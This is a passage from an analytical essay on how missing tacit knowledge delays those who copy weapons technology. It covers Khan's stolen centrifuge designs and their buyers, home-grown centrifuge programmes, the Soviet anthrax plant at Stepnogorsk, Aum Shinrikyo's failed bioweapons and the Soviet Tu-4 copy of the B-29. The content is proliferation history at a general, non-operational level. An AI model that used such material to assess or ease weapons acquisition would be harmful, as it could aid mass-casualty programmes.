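The early bomb programmes cannot show how long missing skill alone delays a captor, because the builders were also waiting for uranium or plutonium. Gas centrifuges, which are machines for making bomb material, allow a better comparison. Several states have obtained centrifuge designs or parts from abroad by theft or secret purchase, and many others have built centrifuges largely on their own. Based on the best available figures, Pakistan, the most successful of the first group, appears to have been slower than the second group, although stolen plans would be expected to save time.

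A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium gas in a cylinder so fast that the slightly lighter form of uranium, which bombs need, partly separates from the heavier and much more common form. One centrifuge produces very little, so a plant links many of them in groups called cascades. A captor therefore has to build one machine that works and then many that work together.

### How the design reached Europe

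Centrifuge technology had already passed between countries before anyone stole it from Europe. Jesse Beams, a physicist at the University of Virginia, first separated isotopes with a centrifuge in 1934, but he could not make the machine reliable enough for the wartime Manhattan Project. The Soviet Union solved the problem after the war with the help of Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner of war. According to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008), American intelligence agents intercepted Zippe when the Soviets released him in the summer of 1956, and he was eventually persuaded to come to Virginia and repeat what he had done as a prisoner.

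Zippe signed a contract with the university in 1958, and in 1960 he described his machine in a report that later circulated openly. His work led to new centrifuges in the United States and at Urenco, a consortium of Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. Zippe had built the Soviet machine, but he had none of its drawings or parts and needed about two years to reproduce it for the Americans.

### Pakistan

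India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, which spurred Pakistan to seek a bomb. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for Urenco in the Netherlands, began copying centrifuge blueprints. In *Peddling Peril*, David Albright writes that Khan left Amsterdam in December 1975, just as the Dutch authorities were growing suspicious. Pakistan therefore received the drawings, a man who had worked at the company, and his European contacts.

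The centrifuge designs that Khan stole from Urenco did not contain everything the designers knew. According to Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, Urenco had abandoned the design before Khan stole it, and his copies were incomplete and inaccurate. They also did not explain why the designers had preferred certain materials or chosen certain dimensions. A builder who has to make substitutions can't tell whether he can safely change a dimension if he doesn't know the reason for it. The laser builders who were told to machine their electrodes precisely had the same difficulty.

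The stolen design was also more complicated than the one Pakistan had planned to build. When the government dropped the simpler machine in favour of Khan's, it had to redo all its enrichment plans. Pakistani industry could not make many of the parts, so Khan built a network of foreign suppliers, which other governments could watch and interrupt.

*A.Q. Khan Discusses Pakistan's Nuclear Program* (Aftergood, 2009) reports the dates Khan gave in a 2009 television interview. He said Pakistan first enriched uranium in April 1978 and reached weapons grade by early 1983. He also said that in December 1984 he wrote to General Zia, the country's ruler, that a weapon could be detonated at a week's notice. By these dates, Pakistan took a little over two years from Khan's flight to first enrich uranium, and about seven to reach weapons grade.

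Montgomery, a political scientist, cites the engineer Scott Kemp's less flattering estimate that Pakistan took six years to complete its eventual centrifuge design, while countries that developed a simpler machine by themselves took an average of two. Both accounts can be true, because producing a first trace of enriched uranium is much easier than building a centrifuge good enough to install throughout a plant. Khan's account of who achieved what, and when, is also self-interested. He had a reputation to protect, and Montgomery describes harmful competition between the uranium and plutonium sides of the programme and little or no supervision of Khan.

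### The bomb design from China

Pakistan received a second and much larger gift in 1982, according to press reports that Dennis cites, when China supplied the blueprints of a bomb and enough highly enriched uranium for two bombs. He judges that this had "minimal effect" on the speed of Pakistan's programme, because the Pakistanis still had to develop for themselves the skills the Chinese had used to build the weapon.

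If the reports and Khan's dates are both right, Pakistan was given a weapon design and the uranium for it in 1982, but Khan did not declare a weapon ready until two to three years later. This case would then separate the effect of skill from that of material better than the Soviet and British bombs do.

Dennis's judgement about whether the blueprints saved time goes beyond his evidence. He does not estimate how long Pakistan would have taken without them. He also does not say how far its own designers had got by 1982, or whether they used the Chinese uranium. A good drawing might have spared the designers a year of mistakes without this showing in the dates. Pakistan did not test a weapon until 1998, so in 1984 the only evidence that it had one was Khan's claim.

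### Libya

Khan later sold old Pakistani centrifuge parts and blueprints on the black market. He seems to have promised Libya far more. Dennis describes a turn-key system, a complete production line that the buyer only has to switch on, including equipment to shape the finished bomb material.

Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have run it. Muammar Qaddafi, Libya's ruler, had already bought expensive Western weapons that nobody in his armed forces could use. Khan later said that his Libyan and Iranian customers lacked the infrastructure, the trained people and the know-how. He had reason to play down what he had given them, but Montgomery's description of the goods supports his claim. The buyers got incomplete plans and used or broken parts for a weak machine, with no quality control and no practical knowledge passed on to them.

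Libya never got a working plant. By 2000 American and British intelligence knew Khan was shipping equipment there. They had infiltrated his network so thoroughly that in 2003 they could follow parts from the factory onto a German-owned ship, the BBC China, and have it stopped. Britain and the United States then persuaded Qaddafi to dismantle the programme, and most of the equipment went to the United States.

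Dennis argues that even with a complete delivery, Libya would have been "held hostage by its supplier" for every skill needed to assemble a weapon, and that an unscrupulous supplier could have sold it slightly defective equipment. A buyer who lacks the skill to build a machine often can't tell whether it is defective.

### Iraq

Iraq began its secret centrifuge programme in the summer of 1987, alongside its older efforts to make bomb material. Its scientists had Zippe's 1960 report, which Carrigan says helped them, but the programme floundered until several disaffected German engineers joined. With their help, Iraq built a modified version of an old Urenco design and tested it in the days before the war of January 1991. Iraq had taken about three and a half years to get one machine running, and the war ended the programme before it had a plant.

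Albright, who had worked with international inspectors in Iraq, told a Wilson Center audience that a German company, H+H Metalform, became a key supplier. In his view, only the war exposed the programme, because inspections and export controls had both missed it.

Iraq also had the chance to buy from Khan but refused because it feared a sting operation. Unlike a thief, who knows that the drawings he copied were the ones the makers used, an illicit buyer has to trust a stranger.

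Among the centrifuge cases, Iraq gives the best evidence that experienced people supply what documents lack. The state and its institutions were the same before and after the Germans came, and its scientists already had a published description of a working centrifuge. The Germans' skill probably does not explain all of Iraq's progress, since they also brought access to equipment, and the Iraqis would presumably have learned something in those years anyway.

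Iraq was meanwhile trying to enrich uranium with calutrons, which the Americans had used at Oak Ridge during the Second World War. Western intelligence agencies apparently assumed that Iraq would start where other countries had left off. They overestimated its skill and so did not expect it to repeat a method from the 1940s. Dennis thinks calutrons might eventually have given Iraq a bomb but would never have made it a major producer.

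### Khan's other customers

Iran received its first centrifuge blueprints and components in 1987, from what investigators eventually identified as Khan's network. It began testing its first complete cascade of 164 machines nineteen years later, in April 2006. Diplomacy explains part of the delay, because Iran suspended enrichment from November 2003 to January 2006, but most of the nineteen years had passed before the suspension began. Montgomery reports that the Iranians recognised the original machine as a poor design but could not test their first centrifuge based on a new design until 2009.

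North Korea had more success. It chose the better of the two Pakistani designs and quickly moved to making the parts at home, probably by 2009. But Khan's help did not bring forward its first nuclear test, in 2006, because that bomb used plutonium.

### Countries that built their own

The strongest evidence against treating missing skill as a great barrier comes from countries that had no stolen plans. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) examines the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and concludes that nearly all states could build the basic machine of the 1960s without foreign help or any material that export controls could keep from them. In a *3 Questions* interview with MIT News, he counts 21 programmes rather than twenty countries, and says his study included interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan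 and Iran.

According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), Kemp found that 14 countries acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources", which many or most developing countries could arguably match today. Australia's centrifuge team began with a chemical engineer and a mechanical engineer, and never had more than six researchers in its first three years. Brazil's early team had between ten and twenty people, although the programme later grew to more than a hundred.

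Kemp's explanation is that the early design requires only ordinary engineering skill. In the 1950s the tools for making it were state of the art, and limited access to them held countries back. This obstacle gradually disappeared as such tools became common in industry during the 1970s and 1980s. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes a passage from his article comparing the labour involved. The wartime enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, which used a different process, employed some 12,000 people at its peak, while a centrifuge plant big enough to enrich uranium for one bomb a year needs a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians.

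The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* describes a once-secret report in which the Union Carbide Nuclear Company, a government contractor, had told the American government much the same thing decades earlier. The company thought that even a relatively undeveloped country could secretly build a small plant, but would need help from more experienced countries to do so quickly.

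Kemp's count includes countries, such as Italy and Sweden, that developed centrifuges but did not go on to build a plant or a bomb. He says most countries that reached this point seem to have been content with the capability. Their success shows that small teams can get a centrifuge to work, which is the step that tacit knowledge is supposed to make difficult. It is weaker evidence that they can build centrifuges in large numbers and run them together, which Iran was only beginning to do after nineteen years.

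Several of the countries Kemp cites were also rich and industrialised. Their engineers had never seen Zippe's machine but knew a great deal about metalwork, motors and vacuum equipment. Dennis says that newcomers to the bomb need both explicit and tacit knowledge in many neighbouring fields, and the same must be true of centrifuges. Kemp's cases are therefore strong evidence that builders don't need the original makers' particular skills, but much weaker evidence that they can do without broad engineering skill, which a country cannot steal with a set of drawings.

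### Why stolen plans helped so little

Union Carbide predicted that foreign help would save time, and the National Security Archive sees Pakistan and Iran as examples of this. Montgomery argues that Khan's network on balance slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, although most accounts blame it for speeding this up. He says the network drew its customers away from simple machines they might have built and towards a difficult one they did not understand.

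His main comparison, six years for Pakistan against two for the home-grown programmes, has an obvious weakness. He himself notes that the states that ask for help are often those least able to use it. Pakistan's industry was weak, so it might have been slow with any design, and it was also trying to build a better machine than the home-grown programmes were. The four-year gap therefore cannot be attributed entirely to the stolen plans. The argument is even weaker for Libya. If nobody there could use Khan's equipment, it is hard to believe that Libyan engineers would otherwise have built a simpler centrifuge in two years.

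Montgomery shows convincingly that using foreign plans can have drawbacks. The plans are based on what the makers' own suppliers, factories and engineers can do, so a country that adopts them may have to reorganise its whole programme around equipment it cannot make. Pakistan, for example, gave up a plan that suited its own industry and adopted one suited to Urenco's.

Jacques Hymans, another political scientist, mostly blames management. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), he argues that rulers who run the state as personal property interfere with their scientists and so destroy the professional commitment that a long technical project needs. Montgomery cites him and other scholars for the finding that personal dictatorships, except military ones, seem to try for nuclear weapons more often than other states but succeed less often.

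Kemp, who thinks the centrifuge itself is the easy part, reaches a conclusion close to Hymans's. He told MIT News that the hard part is knowing how to run a research and development programme. He names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as states whose political, bureaucratic and cultural institutions held them back, and adds that technical barriers can make such weaknesses worse.

Bad management and missing skill are therefore compatible explanations. A captor makes up for missing skill by experiment, and people learn little from experiments if they are afraid to report failures or if each new minister changes the plan. The same gap in knowledge may delay a well-run team by a few weeks and a badly run one by several years. But a badly managed programme can still succeed. Montgomery faults the way Pakistan ran its programme, yet Pakistan got the bomb. North Korea, as personal a dictatorship as any,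 learned to make its own centrifuges.

Weak motivation is a good explanation for Libya, where the programme may have been meant largely as something to bargain away. It also explains why countries such as Sweden and Japan only explored building a weapon. It cannot explain the delays in Pakistan and Iraq, whose governments badly wanted a bomb. Montgomery admits that motivation is hard to study, and researchers may be tempted to infer it from the outcome, concluding that any state that failed had little desire for a bomb.

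Sabotage and interception came late in most of these programmes. They ended Libya's and later damaged Iran's, most famously through Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked its enrichment equipment, but they do not explain why either programme started slowly. The stolen design made both interception and sabotage easier. Khan's customers all used the same parts, so intelligence agencies knew which orders to look for, and knowledge of the machines helped the saboteurs. Anyone who copies an enemy's equipment runs this risk, since the enemy already knows its weak points.

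Carrigan found that the states that succeeded almost never recruited foreigners for any significant part of the work. Instead they sent their own scientists to laboratories abroad, often for training in civilian nuclear energy, and brought them home. Five heads of South African laboratories had trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, and one of them later ran the country's Atomic Energy Board. Such training gives a state people with practical skill who will stay, and it builds the general competence that Libya lacked. The Germans who helped Iraq and the former Soviet weapons scientist whom Iran reportedly brought in as an instructor are partial exceptions, but they dealt with particular gaps in programmes that local staff ran.

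### What makes a technology forgiving

A technology is forgiving if a competent team can make it work without knowing everything its makers knew. Small errors do little harm, and the team can find the serious ones with reasonable effort. The centrifuge was unforgiving in 1943 and fairly forgiving by the 1970s, although the physics was the same. By then, someone had found a simple version that worked, a description of it was in circulation, and ordinary workshops could meet its requirements.

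The wartime failure shows how much the first of these matters. The historian Alex Wellerstein discusses it in *Zippe's Centrifuges* (2012), drawing on Kemp's research. The Manhattan Project tried every known method of enrichment but generally assigned each to one laboratory under one distinguished scientist. Beams did not find the right approach in the time he had, and nobody else was looking for it. The small teams that came later had no better scientists than Beams, but they knew that a simple centrifuge could work.

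A team can also learn to make centrifuges cheaply, by building one, running it, seeing fairly soon whether it holds together, and building another. It has to pay for hundreds more only once the machine works. Someone learning to build a nuclear weapon cannot practise this way, because every attempt uses up scarce plutonium or uranium.

But some centrifuge designs tolerate mistakes much better than others. Khan's stolen design was complicated enough that errors were easy to make and hard to diagnose. Iran's machines came from his network, and sweat from a technician's hands was enough to destroy some of them. The simpler machines in Kemp's history did less separative work but tolerated more error. Makers usually refine a technology for their own factories and experienced staff, which may remove the margin for error that a newcomer needs. A captor who wants to reproduce a seized machine may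 therefore do better to treat it as proof that the technology works and build a cruder version.

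## Soviet anthrax production and Aum Shinrikyo

Scarce uranium and plutonium held up most nuclear programmes, so nobody can say exactly how much of the delay came from missing skill. Biological weapons are a cleaner test of how much skill matters. Hospitals, universities and drug companies use much of the equipment needed to make them, and governments cannot restrict it as tightly as nuclear material. If equipment and publications were enough, more states and terrorist groups would probably have built biological weapons.

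Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches biodefence at George Mason University, has studied the obstacles to developing biological weapons. She and a colleague interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists, technicians and managers. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argues that intangible factors such as skill and organisation constrain small programmes as much as large ones, and matter especially in covert programmes. She expanded the argument in a 2014 book with the same main title. Her cases include a Soviet programme that moved its anthrax work between sites with the makers' full cooperation, and Aum Shinrikyo, a rich Japanese cult that had to learn without such help.

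### From Sverdlovsk to Stepnogorsk

In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military institute in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. At least 68 people died in the outbreak, according to the National Security Archive. The authorities cut back the institute's anthrax work and continued it at a new plant in Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan.

NTI, an American organisation that works on weapons threats, gives the plant's history in *Joint Stock Company "Biomedpreparat-Engineering Center"*. The plant opened in 1982. Core specialists and equipment moved there from Sverdlovsk between 1984 and 1987, and other specialists came from a military research centre in Kirov. By 1988 the plant had developed the deadliest anthrax agent the Soviet Union ever had, though it never went into full production.

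The staff therefore needed about four years from the start of the move, or six from the founding of the plant, even with experienced people, the original equipment and state support. NTI does not say how many specialists moved, or how much of the time they spent learning to work at the new site rather than installing equipment. The staff were also still developing the product, so four years is an upper limit on the time they needed to adapt an existing process.

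Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives an earlier date, saying that Stepnogorsk completed the production process in the early 1980s. She says this in a reply to four reviewers of her book, in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, published by Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016). Her date is hard to reconcile with a move that began only in 1984, so NTI's more detailed chronology seems more reliable. If she is right, the staff adapted much faster.

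The makers here were willing to help, so a captor's main difficulty was absent, but there was still secrecy inside the programme. The Soviet Union had signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons, in 1972, and was breaking it. *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan* (Bozheyeva, Kunakbayev and Yeleukenov, 1999) describes how the authorities built Biopreparat, a nominally civilian network of institutes, parallel to the military system and partly as cover for weapons work. Stepnogorsk reported to Biopreparat, while Sverdlovsk belonged to the Ministry of Defence. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, the authorities also avoided links between parts of the programme so that no individual would know too much, and this made it much harder to turn laboratory results into production.

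Part of Stepnogorsk's official job was to test production methods from other laboratories and issue technical documentation for them, yet it also brought in people who had used those methods. This is only weak evidence that the documents were insufficient, since the Sverdlovsk specialists had lost much of their work and were available anyway. Kathleen Vogel, who studied a former weapons plant in Kazakhstan, reaches a firmer conclusion in *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*. She argues that money, recipes, equipment and infrastructure are not enough to produce a militarily useful weapon without the accumulated experience of people who have done the work.

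In Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that Vector, another Soviet institute, began in the 1970s with leading virologists from Novosibirsk who had never worked on weapons. Weapons scientists from another institute trained them, but they still spent about five years on practice experiments before they had the necessary skills. She thinks they would have taken much longer without the trainers. The Americans had also started with no weapons experience, although they could draw on scientists from Harvard, MIT and Cornell. Former American weapons scientists told her that they had needed about two decades to feel they knew enough about the organisms they worked with.

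These are recollections, and people who spent their careers learning something may overstate how long it takes. But the interviewees did not consistently overstate the difficulty. Soon after the anthrax letters of 2001, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked a Russian scientist whether terrorists could make such a weapon, and he first said it would be easy. When she asked him to go through the whole process, he thought of something else they would have to know at each stage, and he concluded that it was not so simple. American veterans reacted similarly. Her questions may have led them towards that answer, but experts who have practised a skill for decades often forget that they had to learn it.

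### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult led by Shoko Asahara, is best known for releasing a nerve agent, a chemical weapon, on the Tokyo subway in 1995. It had also tried to make biological weapons. *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons*, a collection of long extracts from Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book, puts this effort at six years and about $10 million. The cult worked on two agents and failed at every stage with both.

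Aum had better conditions than most terrorist groups. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes that its organisation, resources and stable surroundings made it more like a state. It could buy equipment and read the scientific literature, but it lacked people who had done similar work. She classes its staff as novices, people with at most a general education in the subject and no relevant practice. The head of the biological programme seems to have had some training in biology, but none that applied to the organisms he had chosen.

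The cult had nobody to hire or ask, so it had to reinvent the skill by trial and error, and did so badly. Aum punished failure harshly, so members reported false results. The cult also moved its operations from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for fear of discovery. Philip Egert, a reviewer in the roundtable by Eden and colleagues, says the cult lost tacit knowledge in the move, as the American and Soviet programmes did on a larger scale when they moved work between sites and teams. Asahara apparently wondered whether American statements about how easy these weapons were to make were meant to mislead groups like his.

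Aum made and used a chemical weapon but failed with biological ones, even though both programmes had the same leader and the same need for secrecy. Bad management and fear alone therefore do not explain the failure. Aum's chemists may have been better qualified than its biologists, but that would still be a difference in skill. Alternatively, biological weapons may be harder for anyone to make. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks they are, because living organisms change and react to their surroundings in ways that chemicals do not.

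### Knowledge that belongs to a team and a place

MacKenzie and Spinardi wrote mostly about the judgement of individual weapons designers. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley puts more weight on what she calls communal knowledge, which a team produces by working together and no member has in full. A weapons programme needs people who study the organism, people who produce it, people who test it and engineers who build the weapon. A problem at a late stage often sends the team back to an earlier one, so these specialists also need the transactional skill that Sims describes in nuclear weapons laboratories.

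She also argues that knowledge is local. Scientists adjust their methods to the equipment, supplies and habits of their own laboratory, often without recording the changes or noticing that they matter. In the podcast she describes a Belgian postdoctoral researcher who went to a New York laboratory to learn a preparation that its experiments depended on, a standard technique taught in universities. After about a year he could do it in New York, but he could not reproduce his work when he returned home. His hosts, who sometimes failed at the preparation themselves, suspected a difference in local conditions but could not say for certain what it was.

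Personal teaching, which helped Collins's laser builders so much, was not enough here. The researcher had demonstrated the skill, but part of what made it work was still in New York. A captor who seized a laboratory's staff and put them to work elsewhere would face the same problem. The staff would probably still do better than strangers with the same papers, because they would know what success looked like. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks this matters a good deal, because people who have seen a result achieved will persist through failures that would make others give up.

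Published papers leave out most of this work. Egert mentions a controversial influenza experiment, published in *Science* in 2012, that some American officials feared terrorists would copy. The team spent ten years preparing the experiment and four years carrying it out, but the article was eight pages long.

Like MacKenzie and Spinardi, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks tacit knowledge decays without practice, as it did among the makers of Fogbank. But she thinks Soviet weapons scientists who had been away from the work for thirty years would still relearn it faster than newcomers.

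This led her to criticise a policy she had once supported. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid many weapons scientists to stay at their old institutes, to keep them from taking jobs in countries such as Iran or North Korea. The interviews convinced her that this was sensible where knowledge was mainly personal, but that where it was communal, the payments kept experienced teams together, often working on the same organisms, and so preserved the skill the policy was meant to let fade. If she is right, a captor should try to get a whole working team, and a state that wants to prevent this should worry less about a single defector than about the loss of a team.

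### How secrecy blocks learning

People learn tacit skills by working near each other, moving between groups, talking informally and admitting mistakes, but most of these also make a secret programme easier to discover. A covert programme therefore separates its staff, spreads out its sites and tells each person as little as possible, so someone with a problem may never find out that a colleague elsewhere has already solved it.

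Secrecy also affects who gets the jobs. Iraq's weapons programmes began with some competent scientists, but the government replaced them with people it considered loyal. In South Africa, a dentist with no background in the subject ran one of the facilities because the head of the programme trusted him. Managers chosen for loyalty or trust have their own reason to keep the work secret, because secrecy hides their failures from their superiors.

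For this reason Ben Ouagrham-Gormley values the Biological Weapons Convention even though it has no system of inspections. Countries that wanted to break the ban had to hide their programmes, which made them harder to find but also less effective. She thinks inspections would hinder such programmes further, even if inspectors never caught anyone. Staff who have to stop work and hide their materials may lose unwritten changes to a procedure.

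A group trying to use captured technology in territory that a stronger rival controls would have the same problem. Its members would need to work together to rediscover the missing skill, but gathering them would risk detection. No successful nuclear programme had to hide from an enemy who could search its laboratories at will.

### What the programmes spent and produced

*Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons* gives Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's figures for five programmes, with their staff divided into three levels of expertise. By her definition, experts had practical experience directly relevant to weapons work, and sub-experts had advanced training in a particular field but no such experience.

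| Programme | Length | Spending | Staff | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | About 60 years | Estimated $35 billion | Included experts | Several working weapons, but engineered organisms stayed at the exploratory stage |
| United States | 27 years | About $700 million | Included experts | A small arsenal |
| Iraq | 20 years | Over $80 million in the last five years alone | Mostly sub-experts | Ineffective bombs |
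| South Africa | 12 years | Over $30 million | Mostly sub-experts | Poisons for assassinations |
| Aum Shinrikyo | 6 years | About $10 million | Novices | Failure at every stage |

The results improve with expertise, which fits her argument, but they also improve with spending and programme length, so the table alone is not enough to tell which mattered most. A group that spent six years and $10 million might have failed even with better people, since Vector's virologists needed five years just to learn the work.

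The best evidence that money was not decisive comes from the two largest programmes. By these figures the Soviet Union spent fifty times as much as the United States. Yet Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says that by the 1960s the two had achieved similar results, although the Soviets had started twenty years earlier. Soviet spending then rose enormously, but the programme still failed to produce weapons based on genetically engineered organisms. This last failure is limited evidence about captured technology, because the Soviet scientists were trying to make something new, which is harder than reproducing a weapon that already works.

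### Too few programmes and too many causes

It is hard to tell which cause mattered most because there were only five programmes and they went wrong in several ways at once. In the roundtable by Eden and colleagues, Hymans and Montgomery praise the book but question how it measures success and accounts for what the Soviet programme achieved. Their own work on nuclear programmes supports similar conclusions to the book's.

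Hymans complains that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book does not define success precisely enough. She replies that she counts a weapon as working if it can cause mass casualties when used, a definition she gave in a footnote. By this standard the United States and the Soviet Union succeeded and the others did not. But Hymans points out that South Africa's programme was mainly supposed to supply assassins, and it did. He also notes that the Sverdlovsk leak might have killed tens of thousands if the wind had blown towards the city, years before the Soviet Union had what the book calls an anthrax weapon. She answers that the leak was an accident involving an unfinished product. That is a fair point about weapons, but his concern remains, because people can do serious harm with a technology long before they have mastered it, and a captor might not need a weapon that can be stored, aimed and relied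 on, as an army does.

Hymans also asks how the Soviet programme achieved anything if its organisation was as bad as the book says. He suggests that its size and fragmentation may have protected scientists from Moscow, while Iraq's hundred or so staff had no such protection from Saddam Hussein. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley rejects this. She says that the secret police, the Communist Party and the official trade unions had people in every Soviet facility, and that the successes came from a few directors and politicians who worked around the system. She adds that South Africa's scientists were completely free from political and military control, and that their director used this freedom to enrich himself.

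Her explanation is plausible but would be hard to disprove. She lists three internal factors (the organisation of the work, management style and social context) and four external (political priority and interference, money, location and foreign help). With seven factors and only five programmes, almost any outcome can be explained afterwards. Montgomery wanted a table comparing all the programmes on every factor, which would at least have shown whether any factor was necessary for success, but she thought it would oversimplify how the factors interact.

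Those who tried to build these weapons were also not a random sample. Her podcast interviewer points out that after the ban, most of those who still wanted them were dictatorships, corrupt officials and cults, none of which had a reputation for running laboratories well. Their failures may therefore be due to their own shortcomings rather than the difficulty of building the weapons, and a competent group might do much better. Egert adds that most terrorists can do more damage sooner with explosives, so the small number of attempts is not itself evidence that the weapons are hard to build.

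Secrecy and fear could explain the failures of Iraq and Aum without tacit knowledge. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley treats secrecy and fear as part of the same explanation, because people who cannot talk freely or admit mistakes do not learn. Vector and the early American programme are the best evidence that learning takes years regardless. Both had strong scientists and state support, Vector also had teachers, and the American programme was legal. The American scientists do not seem to have worked in fear, but about a dozen agencies shared control of their programme, and it was generally a low priority. An unknown part of its two decades was therefore lost to bad organisation.

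### Whether machines remove the need for skill

All of these programmes began in the twentieth century. Biologists have since gained much better tools, including CRISPR, a gene-editing method that became available in 2012. Many people expect such tools to let people with little training do tasks that once took an expert, which sociologists call deskilling. Lynn Eden, who introduces the roundtable, asks whether the book's claims will still hold given CRISPR.

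Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies that using machines requires new skills. Machines seldom automate a whole task, and they produce new faults that the user has to recognise and correct. She cites a former student's research on the PCR machine, the usual example of successful black-boxing. The research found that the machine automates only the temperature changes, and that people still do the rest and deal with what goes wrong. Scientists also have trouble with ready-made laboratory kits. They ask each other for help online, but a solution that worked for one often fails for another. A novice may not be able to tell whether a problem comes from his own mistake or from the equipment.

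She applies the same argument to early AI tools. Researchers at a drug-design company reported that their software had proposed tens of thousands of molecules that might serve as chemical weapons. She objected that nobody had made any of them. Drug companies know that promising designs often fail in development.

Her reply shows that users of new equipment still need skill, but not that they need as much as before or that the skill is as rare. Copying DNA, for example, no longer takes "golden hands". A captor needs to know how many more people can do the work with the machine than without it. *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons* describes the book as valuable but too optimistic on this point.

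Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that technology could lower the barrier. In the book she says that expertise will remain critical unless new technology makes organisms predictable and lets scientists switch easily from one to another. On the Hear This Idea podcast she objects mainly to the assumption that each new tool removes the whole difficulty at once, and says that even a ten per cent improvement would matter. Her interviewer seems right to suggest that her evidence shows new tools taking effect slowly rather than never.

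He also asks her to imagine an automated assistant that could look at a researcher's cells, say whether they were healthy and suggest what had gone wrong. The assistant would supply judgement that novices usually have to learn beside an experienced colleague. She doubts that a machine could contain such judgement. Researchers have since begun to test this in laboratory trials with AI assistance.

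## Captured aircraft and stolen aircraft designs

When the Soviet Union set out to copy an American bomber, it had complete examples that flew, an advantage over the builders of bombs, centrifuges and biological weapons, who mostly worked from documents, memories or hired experts. Three B-29 Superfortresses landed near Vladivostok in 1944 after bombing Japanese targets, and a fourth crashed nearby. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009), the United States had spent about $3 billion on the B-29, more than on the atomic bomb. It had refused to supply any to the Soviet Union. Moscow interned the crews because it was not yet at war with Japan and did not want to provoke it, and it never returned the aircraft.

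### Flying a captured bomber

The Soviet navy quickly learned to fly the B-29. Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R*, by the museum curator Von Hardesty, describes how Semyon Reidel, a naval test pilot and engineer, had a few weeks to study the first of the three bombers. The Americans had left manuals on board and Reidel knew English, so he and some technicians went through the aircraft with a dictionary and relabelled every switch. He took off on 9 January 1945, a little over five months after the Americans landed. In June he flew the bomber to Moscow with only a co-pilot and an engineer.

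Reidel apparently managed without the American crew, who had gone to a camp in Central Asia. He already had most of the skill he needed because he had spent much of the war ferrying American aircraft to the front. The regiment that later received the bomber also had pilots who flew other American types. A captor with no experienced pilots could easily have lost the aircraft on its first flight.

Maintaining the bomber was harder. Soviet engineers eventually replaced its American engines with Soviet ones, for which they had parts. The bomber flew for nearly a decade and carried a rocket-powered research aircraft under its wing, but it became increasingly difficult to maintain, and the Soviets scrapped it in about 1954.

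### Building the Tu-4

Manufacturing more B-29s was a far bigger job. In June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to produce an exact copy, later called the Tu-4, within two years. Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief who also oversaw the Soviet bomb project, enforced the deadline.

Tupolev's engineers dismantled one of the three aircraft, grounded another as a reference and kept the third flying for tests and training. They also took parts from the wreck of the fourth. They measured, weighed and photographed every piece of the dismantled bomber, worked out what it was made of, and passed it to a team responsible for reproducing it. In Smithsonian magazine, Hardesty counts some 105,000 parts, for which a thousand draftsmen produced 40,000 detailed drawings. The work involved 64 design bureaus and more than 900 factories and institutes. A senior official in each ministry had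 to explain late or faulty parts to Beria.

Soviet factories could not always make a part that engineers had measured. The B-29's standard aluminium skin was a sixteenth of an inch (1.5875 millimetres) thick, and Soviet mills could not produce such sheet. Engineers therefore worked out how strong each piece had to be and chose thicker or thinner Soviet sheet, between 0.8 and 1.8 millimetres, while keeping the weight within one per cent of the original. Walter Boyne, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, says that the draftsmen converted all the American measurements to metric. Hardesty says that Tupolev decided against this to save time, but both agree that the sheet metal had to change. American plastics, synthetic fabrics and lubricants were also especially hard to reproduce.

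Tupolev did not copy everything on the B-29. The Soviet Union had built American Wright engines under licence for years, so he used a Soviet engine descended from those. He also replaced the machine guns with Soviet cannon. Soviet factories could not make tyres big enough for the landing gear, so agents bought them on the war-surplus market in the West. But the engineer I. I. Toropov did reproduce the remote-controlled gun system, which used analogue computers. Western observers had thought Soviet industry could not build such a system.

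| Milestone | Date | Time since the first B-29 landed |
|---|---|---|
| First flight by a Soviet crew | January 1945 | 5 months |
| Order to copy the bomber | June 1945 | 11 months |
| First Tu-4 leaves the factory | February 1947 | 2 years 7 months |
| First flight of a Tu-4 | May 1947 | 2 years 10 months |
| Tu-4 fully in service | 1948–49 | About 4 to 5 years |

The first Tu-4s had engines that overheated, propellers that ran out of control, and landing gear that often failed. On one flight an engine caught fire, and nine of the eleven crew parachuted out before the fire died and the pilot landed safely. The first American B-29s also had overheating engines, so missing skill does not explain every fault. The Soviet fleet eventually reached about 845 Tu-4s.

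Tupolev's engineers could compare Soviet parts with those in the captured American bombers, while Soviet atomic bomb designers could only redo Fuchs's calculations. This may also be why fear did less damage here than in Aum Shinrikyo, since a supplier could hardly claim that a bad part matched when Tupolev had the original. Fear did cause some waste, as when the team copied a repair patch in the fuselage so that the police could not accuse them of disobeying Stalin.

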